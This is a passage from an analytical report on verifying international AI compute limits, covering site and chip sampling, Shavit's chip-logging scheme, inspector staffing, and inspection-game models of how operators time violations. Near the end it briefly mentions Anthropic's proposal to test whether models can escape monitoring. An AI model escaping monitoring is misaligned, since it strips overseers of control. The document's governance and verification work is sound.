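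With a q of 0.9, catching one of five violating sites takes about 205 visits. At 228 chips a visit, the team examines about 47,000 chips, less than 1% of the 5 million on the list. Examining 451 chips at each site would raise q to 0.99 and cut the number of visits by about 18, to about 187. If checking a chip takes one minute, the larger sample would increase the checking time per visit from just under four hours to seven and a half.

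It can be tempting to go further and examine a very large number of chips at very few sites, because the total looks impressive. But chips in the same building tend to share the same fate. Suppose 50 of the 500 sites are in violation and each of them is missing 20% of its 10,000 chips, so that 2% of all the chips on the list are missing. An inspectorate with time to check 1,000 chips could divide them in several ways:

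| Buildings visited | Chips checked in each | Chance of finding a missing chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | over 99% |

If the team checks chips in only one building, the first few dozen show whether that site is a violator. Checking more chips there adds almost no information, and the team learns nothing about the other 499 sites.

Veterinary researchers have the same problem with animals in herds. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, measures it with the "design effect", which is 1 + (b − 1)ρ. Here b is the number of animals tested in each herd, and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between herds. ρ ranges from 0, when herds don't differ, to 1, when all the animals in a herd are alike. The sample size divided by the design effect is the number of independently chosen animals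 that would give an equally precise estimate of the overall rate of disease.

In the example of the missing chips, ρ is about 0.18. A thousand chips from one building have a design effect of about 185, so they give about as much information as five chips chosen independently from the whole list. Ten chips from each of 100 buildings have a design effect of about 2.7 and give about as much information as 377 independently chosen chips. Stevenson reports that ρ is typically below 0.05 for non-communicable diseases and that values above 0.4 are uncommon. ρ could well be higher for compute violations, since a manager who decides to break a rule may use a whole hall of servers to do it.

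A European plan for finding a brain disease in deer shows how much clustering can lower the chance of detection. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* recommends testing 3,000 animals in each country over three years, 30 in each of up to 100 areas. The plan assumes that this gives a 95% chance of finding the disease if 0.1% of animals have it, which is right if the sick animals are scattered evenly. If they are all in 1% of the areas, with one animal in ten infected there, the chance is only about 62%, because the testers will often miss those areas.

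Travel time justifies some clustering of checks at each site. A team that has flown to Johor should check more than ten chips before it leaves, even though an eleventh check would be more informative in another country. The efficient number of checks per site depends on how long a trip takes compared with a check, and for most data center inspections the trip will take much longer.

### Large sites and small ones

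The calculations so far assume that every site has the same size and the same chance of a visit, but the data centers that Epoch AI covers range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. This variation makes it risky to plan with an average. The IAEA formula uses one when it divides a significant quantity by the typical content of an item. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) examined this assumption for nuclear items whose contents vary, in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*. In their model the violator empties as few items as possible, so the number of defective items depends on which ones it picks. With data centers, an average might suggest that a violator needs five sites when one very large campus would be enough.

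Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the list into groups of similar sites and drawing a separate sample from each. Suppose a forbidden operation uses 50,000 chips, and 20 of the 500 sites could each hide all of them, while the other 480 could hide at most 10,000 each. Without separate groups, the verifier has to allow for a single violating site anywhere on the list, and needs 450 visits for a 90% chance of catching it. With separate groups, the verifier gets the same chance among the large sites by visiting 18 of the 20. A violator using only small sites would need at least five of them, so 177 visits are enough there. The total is 195 visits, less than half as many, and the verifier needs only a rough idea of each site's size.

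Separate inspection plans for each group can leave a gap if a violator takes part of what it needs from each. In the enrichment example, Bevill and colleagues calculated that a violator choosing among enriched, natural and depleted uranium does best by taking about 80% of a significant quantity from the enriched cylinders and the rest from the depleted ones. That 80% is 59.8 kg, so the violator needs to tamper with only one 60 kg enriched cylinder. Inspectors examine 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, which gives them an 8.8% chance of choosing the one that was tampered with. The small chance of noticing the missing depleted uranium raises the total chance of detection to 11.2%. A verifier of AI chips would need to do the same calculation for training runs that combine part of a large campus with several small sites.

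Sampling in proportion to size gives sites that hold more a higher chance of selection, without dividing the list into groups. Rivers's *Sampling Strategies for Physical Inventories and Confirmation/Verification Measurement Programs* recommends considering this method or stratification for US Department of Energy inventories, so that inspectors put more effort into the more important material.

Colossus 2, the largest campus that Epoch AI covers, has about 8% of the computing power capacity of all 99 sites. If inspectors made ten draws in proportion to power, allowing repeats, they would have a 56% chance of visiting it at least once and a 3% chance of visiting a given 50-megawatt site. In a simple random sample of ten different sites, every site would have a 10% chance of a visit. If inspectors draw sites in proportion to their number of chips and check the same number of chips per draw,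 every chip on the list has the same chance of selection at each draw, whatever the size of its site.

This method suits rules about large amounts of compute, because a violator that needs half a million chips will have trouble avoiding large sites. It works poorly for rules with low thresholds. The BIS rule on remote access applies from roughly 760 H100s, which would fit in a data center far too small to be visited often. A verifier enforcing both kinds of rule would have to reserve some visits for small sites and choose those sites in a separate random draw.

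## How many chips must be examined to catch a large training run?

Counting chips doesn't show how they were used, so inspectors can check past use by sampling chips only if each chip keeps some record of what it did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out the first detailed scheme of this kind, including how many chips inspectors would have to examine.

### Fingerprints of the model in memory

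A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) across many chips. At any moment during training, each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally freezes the chip briefly, copies this piece to the owner's storage, and computes its hash, a short code that in practice no other data will produce. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The firmware must make these copies at random times, or the owner could load fake weights just before each one.

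The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, with its settings, its data and intermediate versions of the model. For each hash, the owner must produce the transcript of the run it came from. The two sides then re-run parts of that transcript on a neutral computer cluster and check whether they get the recorded weights. The verifier can use a genuine transcript to work out how much compute the run used. Re-running it on a neutral cluster keeps the owner's data and model secret.

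An owner could still disable the firmware or hide some of the logs, so Shavit wants physical inspections. Inspectors pick chips at random by serial number and either visit them or have the owner send them to a neutral site. They confirm the serial number, read the hashes and look for tampering. Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that inspectors would find. One chip with an unexplained hash or signs of tampering is enough to expose a run that used thousands.

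This makes surprise less important than in the visits discussed so far. An owner who hears a week in advance which chips the inspectors want can't easily remove a record that the chip made months ago. (The owner could, however, leave the logging firmware off until just before the inspection, so Shavit suggests that chips should prove remotely, at an earlier date, that they have installed it.)

### The formula

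Shavit's formula gives s, the number of chips to examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − x)] × (Tm ÷ T), where x = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

The symbols are:

- p, the detection probability that the verifier wants
- H, the threshold, in operations
- a, the number of operations that one chip can do in a day
- C, the number of chips in the stock that the inspectors sample from
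- T, the length of the training run in days
- Tm, the length of a monitoring period in days, which is also how soon after the run ends the verifier wants to catch it
- f, the average number of snapshots that a chip logs per day

A violator needs at least H/(aT) chips to finish the training run in T days, even if they all run at full speed. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. To be incriminating, the chip must also have logged a snapshot. Snapshots come at random, so the chance that a chip logs at least one in a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying the two chances gives x, the chance that one sampled chip is incriminating.

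The chance that all s chips in one round are innocent is (1 − x)^s. A run of T days lasts through T/Tm rounds, so the chance of missing it every time is (1 − x)^(s × T/Tm). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula. (One line of Shavit's derivation gives the chance of success in every round instead of at least one, but the next line has the right expression.)

Shavit's examples use a 90% detection probability, a 30-day monitoring period and an average of one snapshot every ten days, which gives a chip a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot. For small x, the number of chips to examine per year is then about 2.4 divided by the share of the stock that the run would occupy if it lasted a year. The 2.4 is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30, divided by 0.95. More frequent snapshots could lower the 2.4 only to 2.3, but one snapshot every 100 days would raise it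 to 8.9.

Shavit gives sample sizes for two training runs. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, the work of ten H100s running for a year. If the owner has 1,000 H100s, that is 1% of the stock, and inspectors must examine 243 chips a year. A hypothetical 280-billion-parameter model, trained by the same recipe as DeepMind's Chinchilla, would take 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the work of 314 H100s for a year. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, that is 0.3% of the stock, and inspectors must examine 771.

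A snapshot taken before a run reaches the threshold H does not prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped there. The formula therefore gives a 90% chance of detection only for runs of at least 2H, in which any snapshot from the second half is incriminating. To have the same chance of catching any run of 10^26 operations, a government would have to set the legal limit at half that, and its inspectors would have to examine twice as many chips. Catching runs before they finish would require an even lower limit and more samples.

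### Slower runs and wider ones

A violator might try to hide a run by using fewer chips for longer. Each round of sampling is then less likely to catch the run, but there are more rounds, and Shavit found that the two effects almost cancel. Suppose a run uses 1% of the stock and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it. If the owner uses a hundredth as many chips for 100 times as long, the chance falls only to 89.9%. For a run that starts with 20% of the stock, the same change lowers the chance from 90% to about 87%. Few developers would wait that long for such a small reduction in the chance of being caught.

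A violator who shortens a training run by using more chips is easier to catch. Some chips will finish their part without logging a snapshot, but the total number of snapshots stays the same and they are spread over more chips. At Shavit's logging rate, cutting a run from 30 days to 10 by tripling the number of chips leaves evidence on about twice as many chips.

### The staffing estimate, then and now

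In 2023 Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of about 10^25 operations. Shavit assumed that in a few years there would be ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would then have to examine 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

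The world has already passed that point. Ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, equal 30 million H100s. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for July 2026. The large sites held about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total would have reached about 70 million by early December.

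The table redoes the estimate with Shavit's other assumptions unchanged, including 10^15 operations per second for an H100:

| Threshold (operations) | H100s needed for a one-year run | Chips to examine per year, July 2026 | Chips to examine per year, December 2026 (projected) | Inspectors, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 317 | 336,000 | 535,000 | 535 |
| 10^26 | 3,170 | 33,600 | 53,500 | 54 |
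| 10^27 | 31,700 | 3,360 | 5,350 | 6 |

A few inspectors could therefore catch training runs of 10^27 operations, if the chips kept logs. Catching runs of 10^25 operations would require an inspectorate almost twice as large as the IAEA's was in 2021.

The world's chips could now perform about 2.2 × 10^30 operations a year, and the number of chips that inspectors must examine depends on the share of this total that a run at the threshold would use. Thirty million H100s and ten million chips that are three times as fast require the same sample, because a given run uses the same share of either stock's output. Examining 242 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run that uses 1% of the total, and examining 2,420 gives the same chance for a run that uses 0.1%. If the threshold stays at 10^25 operations while total output grows 3.3-fold a year, inspectors must examine 3.3 times as many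 chips each year as the year before. The number would stay the same if governments raised the threshold as fast as output grew.

This assumes that inspectors are equally likely to sample any given unit of compute. A violator could lower its chance of appearing in a simple random sample of chips by using its fastest ones, because it would need fewer of them. Inspectors can remove that advantage by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed.

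The estimate could be off by about a factor of two in either direction. Shavit assumes that training uses every chip at full speed. If a real run achieved 40% of full speed, it would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, and inspectors could take 60% fewer samples. But an H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as the 16-bit ones that Shavit counts, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic would occupy half as many chips, and inspectors would need twice as many samples.

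The figure of 1,000 chips a year per inspector is also an assumption, and nobody has yet tested it on real logs. It equals about four chips per working day, which seems reasonable if owners send their chips to a laboratory, as Shavit suggests, but is optimistic if inspectors have to travel. The team can't reduce travel by taking its whole sample from a few large sites, because chips in one building often work on the same run. If an inspector managed only two chips a day, the staff would have to double.

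### Chips that keep no log

A bigger problem is that the logs don't exist. In 2023, Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips were already on the market and that many lacked the necessary security features, which might be impossible to add later. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test a secure processor in less than two years and then fit it beside existing AI chips, where it could, among other things, save snapshots of the chips' memory.

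*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones most needed for treaties were still the least mature. These include meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of how an owner trained a model. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for them to become widespread enough. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. They might be adequate for domestic rules on cooperative companies.

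Even if new chips soon began keeping logs, older chips would not. If every chip sold from January 2027 kept logs and the stock continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, chips without logs would make up less than a tenth of the total after two years. But as long as they kept working, they could still perform about 2.2 × 10^30 operations a year, enough for 22,000 training runs of 10^26 operations each. Inspectors would not detect any of those runs by examining the new chips.

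The transcripts have a similar gap. Shavit presented how to stop an owner from forging one as an open research problem. Re-running parts of them also requires a computer cluster that rival states both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Recording the traffic between chips might provide some of the same evidence without new firmware, though the verifier would still have to interpret it.

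### Exempted chips

Shavit's scheme deliberately leaves some chips unmonitored. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which the firmware had no simple way to distinguish from training in 2023. Shavit also wanted to spare education and small research projects the overhead. The verifier could therefore vouch only for the chips it monitors, and would have to press owners to include more of them over time.

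If governments exempted 1% of today's stock of chips, those 700,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 220 runs of 10^26 operations a year. To rule out even one such run a year, governments could exempt no more than about 3,170 H100-equivalents worldwide, or 0.005% of the stock. An exemption is safe only if something else prevents the chips from working together, such as limiting groups of chips to slow outside links, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Shavit had mentioned restricting the links but left open how inspectors would confirm the restriction.

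Software that recognizes training could reduce the need for exemptions. According to Ansari, classifiers based on power use, network traffic and similar signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those results came from cooperative settings, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work.

Companies could also keep the records themselves. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its workloads in chip-hours, with details such as the user, the model and the type of work. They concede that the basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to check what share of its compute a company spends on making models more capable.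 But an error of 6% would be far too large for enforcing a cap on single runs. At a company with a million H100s, it would equal the compute of 60,000 H100s, enough for about 19 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year.

### Owners who share a run

Shavit worried that several owners could each lend a few chips to the same run, perhaps because their government had ordered them to. Suppose ten companies have 100,000 H100s each. Inspectors would have to examine 76 of one company's chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^26 operations carried out entirely there. If all ten companies share the run equally and the inspectors audit only one, the chance of detection drops to about 20%.

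Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole world's stock of chips. This takes many more samples than auditing one company, but no more than auditing each of the ten separately. If inspectors examine 76 chips at each company, 760 in all, the chance of catching the shared run returns to 90%. Splitting a run doesn't help violators avoid detection as long as inspectors sample every owner in proportion to its compute.

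Inspectors can't skip small owners any more than they can skip small data centers. Four companies with 900 H100s each could together complete a training run of 10^26 operations within a year. Any international inspectorate would therefore need access to small companies in many countries and a complete list of their chips.

### Better algorithms

Governments that limit training runs usually care about what the resulting model can do, and use the number of operations as a proxy. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so the threshold for that capability has to fall. Shavit expected this to increase the number of samples needed, but thought that runs near the frontier, which may matter most, would remain easy to catch for the foreseeable future.

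*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The researchers placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share a training recipe, so the differences between them show how much capability extra compute adds. On average, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points. Among the leading models, capability rose by another 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms. Getting the same 0.297 points from compute alone would take about six times as many operations (e^(0.297/0.168)).

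The sample has to grow about 20-fold each year, because the threshold falls by a factor of 6 while the stock of chips grows by a factor of 3.3. A rule that covers runs of 10^27 operations today, with a sample of about 5,350 chips, would need a threshold of 1.7 × 10^26 a year from now and a sample of about 106,000. A year after that, the sample would be 2.1 million chips and would require about 2,100 inspectors.

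The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Next year's sample would be about 18,000 chips at the low end and almost 900,000 at the high end. That range is too wide to plan an inspectorate around, but a rate near the middle would make the sample too large for a small team within a year or two.

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the problem already exists. On December 4, 2026, the company's chief science officer published data on its models' training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.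 Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Policing a threshold of 10^27 operations would take only six inspectors, but most of the year's Claude models would fall below it. A threshold of 10^26 would take nine times as many inspectors, and the same models would still fall below it. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk. Ansari mentions a recommendation to raise this to 10^26. If the EU ever sampled chips to enforce the rule, the change would cut the work by nine-tenths, but it would also exclude models that were at or near the frontier in 2026.

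The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Such agreements assume that dangerous training needs large clusters, which governments can watch. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figures cover most Claude models but perhaps not the most capable ones. He guesses that training Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could match it with a third as many.

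If Nesov is right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still just about cover a repeat of Anthropic's best work from mid-2026, though probably not for long. A smuggler could also manage a run of that size. The 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia's auditors reportedly failed to find could complete one in about two months if they were H100s running at 40% of full speed.

Kaplan prefers not to rely on any single measure. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes to combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and evidence of how far AI is developing its successors, and to place independent evaluators inside the companies. Sampling chips could still help those evaluators, who can test only the models they know about. If a hash from a sampled chip matched none of the declared runs, they would learn that there was an undeclared one.

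## How should visits be spread when the other side plans around them?

The sample sizes so far rest on the assumption that violations are fixed, like faulty cylinders in a store. But an operator can study the inspectors' habits and then decide whether, when and where to cheat. In the 1960s, arms control researchers began to analyze this problem as an inspection game, a model in which an inspector with a limited number of visits faces a party that decides whether and when to violate. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of this work.

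### One site and one decision

Take a single data center, with invented figures. A violation earns the operator $10 million if nobody notices and costs it $90 million if inspectors find it. A visit costs the inspectorate $100,000 and always exposes a violation. An undetected violation does $20 million of harm to the public, and a detected one does $10 million. Each side has to choose before it knows what the other is doing. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with the inspectorate's first and the operator's second:

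| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit | −0.1, 0 | −10.1, −90 |
| Inspectors stay away | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |

No pair of fixed choices in this table is stable. If the operator is sure to comply, the inspectors save money by staying away. But if the inspectors are sure to stay away, the operator violates, so a visit becomes worthwhile and the operator complies again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides randomize, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by switching.

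If inspectors visit with probability p, the operator gains 10(1 − p) − 90p on average from a violation, which is zero when p is 10%. If the operator violates with probability v, the inspectorate loses 20v on average by staying away and 0.1 + 10v by visiting. These losses are equal when v is 1%. In equilibrium, then, the inspectors visit 10% of the time and the operator violates 1% of the time.

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the government raised the operator's loss from $90 million to $190 million, the inspectors would respond by cutting the inspection rate to 5%, and the operator would still cheat 1% of the time. But halving the cost of a visit would halve the rate of cheating.

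Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, solved a game of this kind for ticket checks on Munich's public transportation. In 1997 the city treasurer had complained that fines brought in only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost. In the model, the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine (for example, 5% for a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60), and just enough passengers dodge the fare for the fines to cover the cost of checking. Munich's rate was close to the model's. Avenhaus thinks the income fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and got away, and partly because the inspectors didn't sufficiently consider differences in when and how often passengers travel. Data center operators could also identify inspectors before a check if they learn of the trip from a visa application.

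### When compliance pays

Call the operator's gain from an undetected violation b and its loss from a detected one c, both measured against what it would have had by complying. With detection probability p, a violation is worth (1 − p)b − pc on average. Compliance pays at least as well when

p ≥ b/(b + c)

Under this deterrence condition, the required detection probability depends only on the ratio of c to b, so it can be the same for a rule with small stakes and a rule with huge ones.

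Take again the exporter that ships $100 million of servers to a front company and risks a fine of up to $200 million. Suppose it would make a profit of $20 million and would keep that even if BIS found out. Its loss is then the fine minus $20 million. The first fine in the table is the legal maximum, and the other two are illustrations:

| Fine | Loss if detected (c) | c compared with b | Detection probability needed |
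|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $180 million | 9b | 10% |
| $40 million | $20 million | b | 50% |
| $25 million | $5 million | b/4 | 80% |

Deterrence depends on the fine the seller expects to pay. If BIS rarely imposes the maximum, as Senate staff complained, the lower rows are more realistic, and it takes a great many inspections to make up for the weak fine.

These are the probabilities of detecting a violation at any point while it lasts. If a violation lasts a year and inspectors always detect it when they visit, a 5.6% chance of a visit each month is enough to reach 50%.

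The reasoning is the same as in the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. If offenders care only about the average result, society can save on police by catching fewer of them and punishing those more harshly. Becker suggests that this is why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture. A compute regulator that could credibly threaten a loss of 99b would need a detection probability of only 1%.

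Heavier penalties probably couldn't make up for a low chance of detection. A company can lose no more than it owns, and the front companies in the smuggling cases own very little. Becker also notes that judges and juries may balk at convicting when the punishment is very severe. Offenders may also care about the risk itself, not only the average loss. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offenses more than the severity of punishment. In Becker's model, that means the offenders liked risk. An inspectorate would deter such people more by raising the chance of detection by a tenth than by raising the penalty by a tenth.

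False alarms raise the required detection probability because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose c is 9b, and a compliant operator has a 10% chance of a false alarm that costs it 5b in lost business and legal fees. Complying then costs it 0.5b on average. To deter a violation, the violator's average net loss must be at least as large, so the required detection probability rises from 10% to 15%.

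### Announcing the rate

In the mixed equilibrium of the first example, the inspectorate loses $200,000 on average, nearly all of it from violations. It can cut this loss to $11,000 by announcing an inspection rate of 11% and sticking to it. At that rate, the operator would lose $1 million on average by violating, so it complies, and the inspectorate pays only for its visits. The number of visits is almost the same as before.

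Michael Maschler, a game theorist, worked out the idea of inspector leadership, or commitment, in 1966. The inspector announces an inspection strategy in advance and is bound to follow it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, points out that only the inspector can do this, because an operator has a legal duty to comply and can't announce that it will cheat 1% of the time. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the result to inspections that sometimes raise false alarms. Under reasonable assumptions, a party that knows the procedures in advance still complies.

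Once the promise of inspections has persuaded every operator to comply, each visit costs money and finds nothing, and a finance ministry will ask why the visits continue. If the inspectors quietly cut back to 5%, they save a little money until operators notice and have reason to violate the rules again.

So the inspectorate has to commit itself to a plan in advance. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a randomizing device whose odds others can verify, and suggests that a treaty could set an overall inspection frequency and use a public device of this kind. The dates still have to stay secret until the visits happen. To do both, the inspectorate could draw the whole year's visits in January, deposit an encrypted copy with a court, and release the key in December. Anyone could then check that it had made every visit in the draw. A law reserving money for random visits would also help,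 since the inspectorate could not spend it on anything else.

### A few visits over many months

A model with a single decision leaves out time. Real inspectors have a yearly budget, and operators can count the visits as they happen. Dresher (1962) was the first to study this situation, in a RAND memorandum titled *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In Dresher's model, the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

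In the simplest version, the operator may violate once, in any month it chooses. It gains 1 if no inspector comes that month and loses 1 if one does. It sees each visit and knows how many remain. Working backward from the last month solves the game.

With two months and one visit, let p be the chance that the inspector comes in the first month. An operator that violates at once gets 1 − 2p on average. An operator that waits gets 1 if the inspector has already come, since the second month is then safe. If the inspector has not come, the visit must fall in the second month, so the operator complies and gets 0. Waiting therefore gets the operator p on average. The inspector does best by making the two averages equal, so 1 − 2p = p, which gives p = 1/3 and an average payoff of 1/3 to the operator.

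With three months and one visit, violating at once is again worth 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth 1 if the inspector comes in the first month, and otherwise leaves the two-month game, which is worth 1/3. Setting 1 − 2p equal to p + (1 − p)/3 gives p = 1/4, and the game is worth 1/2 to the operator. The inspector should come in the first, second and third months with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A second visit would cut the operator's expected gain to 1/7.

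The last month gets a double share of the visit probability because the threat of inspection has to last until then. If the inspector comes early, the operator faces no further inspection that period. In a twelve-month version with one visit, the operator expects 11/13 of the full gain, or about 85%.

Higher penalties reduce the operator's expected gain, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, because the operator can always wait for the visit and violate afterward. If the operator loses 9 when caught, for example, the best three-month plan schedules the visit for the last month with probability 10/12, and the operator expects to gain 1/6. Committing to a schedule does not solve the problem either. Von Stengel shows that an operator facing an announced schedule of this kind complies while visits remain, then violates in every month left, up to the number of violations it had planned.

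The inspectorate can avoid this by fixing the probability of a visit each month instead of the number of visits. With a penalty of 9, a chance of slightly more than 10%, drawn independently each month, makes cheating unattractive in every month, including the month after a visit. This takes only about 0.3 visits on average over three months, whereas one guaranteed visit in that period still left the operator a profit.

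Independent random draws might send inspectors to a single site three times in one quarter and then not for two years, which is awkward for staffing. With 500 sites, the total number of visits is steadier. Giving each site a 10% chance of a visit each month would produce about 50 visits a month, and usually between 37 and 63. The team needs some spare capacity for the busy months, and it has to leave sites in the draw after visiting them. It also shouldn't use up its travel money by October, or every operator can expect two months without inspections. BIS's traveling teams reached some countries only every two or three years, so a company there could expect a much longer period without inspections once a team had left.

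Holding visits in reserve isn't always right. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, considers someone who has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in a river each day for 20 days. Disposing of a truckload legally costs half as much as being caught dumping it, and the dumper can continue after being caught. An inspector with only one visit for the 20 days should use it on the first day with probability 1/2. Any day is as good as another for catching a truck, so the inspector has less reason to wait.

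Renting chips to a forbidden customer every month resembles the truckloads, at least if each month is penalized separately and the operator stays in business. A single secret training run is closer to Dresher's game, since the violator may want to succeed only once. To enforce a rule against that kind of violation, the inspectorate needs to ensure that a visit remains possible until the end.

Von Stengel also found that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it, the best probability of a visit depends only on how many months and visits are left. It is the same whether the operator plans one violation or several, and whether or not it has already got away with one, so inspectors can follow the plan without knowing what they have missed.

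### Large sites and small ones

Sites also differ in how much a violator can gain from them. Suppose a country has 10 large sites and 490 small ones. A violation is worth $49 million at a large site and $1 million at a small one, and the loss if detected is $49 million at either. The deterrence condition then requires a detection probability of 49/98, or 50%, at each large site and 1/50, or 2%, at each small one. If visits always expose violations, the inspectorate needs 5 visits to large sites and 9.8 to small ones in each period, about 15 in all.

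Spreading the same 15 visits evenly would give every site a 3% chance of a visit. Small sites would get more coverage than deterrence requires, while the operator of a large site could expect to gain $46 million by cheating. The team would have to make 250 visits to deter everyone at a uniform rate. If visits exposed only half of violations, the targeted plan would need about 30 visits, including one to every large site in every period.

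When the team has fewer visits than it needs, it has to think about displacement. A smuggler that can place its chips at any of the 500 sites will choose the one with the best combination of profit and risk. Extra visits to a site that it would not have chosen anyway achieve nothing. The inspectors should keep adding coverage to the violator's best option until some other site becomes equally attractive, and then raise both together. This is how the best plan changes with the number of visits:

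| Visits per period | Coverage of large sites | Coverage of small sites | Violator's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | $49 million |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | $19.6 million |
| 5 | 49% | almost 0% | $1 million |
| 10 | 49.5% | 1% | $0.5 million |
| 15 | just over 50% | just over 2% | none |

The first five visits remove 98% of the gain, and the next ten remove the rest. Whether those ten are worth making depends on how much harm a violation at a small site does, which in turn depends on how low the rule's threshold is.

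Economists and computer scientists study this kind of problem as a security game. In the version Jain, An and Tambe describe, the defender and the attacker each have two payoffs for every target, one if it is covered when the attack comes and one if it is not. Their example has two targets, and the attacker gains 1 by attacking either one if it is uncovered and loses 1 if it is covered. The defender gains 10 by stopping an attack on the first target and loses 10 by failing to stop one on the second. If a single guard covers each target half the time, the attacker has no preference between them. Moving one percentage point of coverage from the first target to the second makes the attacker choose the first, where the defender expects to gain 4.9. Inspectors could steer violators in the same way toward sites where a violation would do the least harm.

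*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that uses a security game to schedule police at Los Angeles International Airport. It has chosen where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport since August 2007, and has also assigned dog patrols to the eight terminals since November 2007. ARMOR assumes that an attacker will watch the police for a while before choosing a target. For each time slot, it calculates the best probability for every combination of checkpoints, then picks one at random using those probabilities. If roads A and B lead to valuable targets and road C doesn't, two checkpoints might go to A and B 70% of the time and to each of the other two pairs 15% of the time.

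Before ARMOR, the police had alternated their checkpoints, which an observer could learn to predict. People are also bad at making up random schedules. ARMOR lets officers force or forbid a checkpoint, for instance because of a tip, but warns them when this departs too far from the calculated odds. An inspectorate would need a similar rule about overrides, because if managers can cancel any inconvenient visit, hard-to-reach sites will soon be safe from inspection.

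In a test with the airport's data, three dog teams placed by ARMOR did better than six placed with equal probability at every terminal. The researchers measured this with the model's own payoffs, so it shows what weighting can achieve if those payoffs are right. The evidence from actual use is weaker. Police were pleased with the system and made several arrests at the scheduled checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport, but this doesn't show how many attackers the system deterred.

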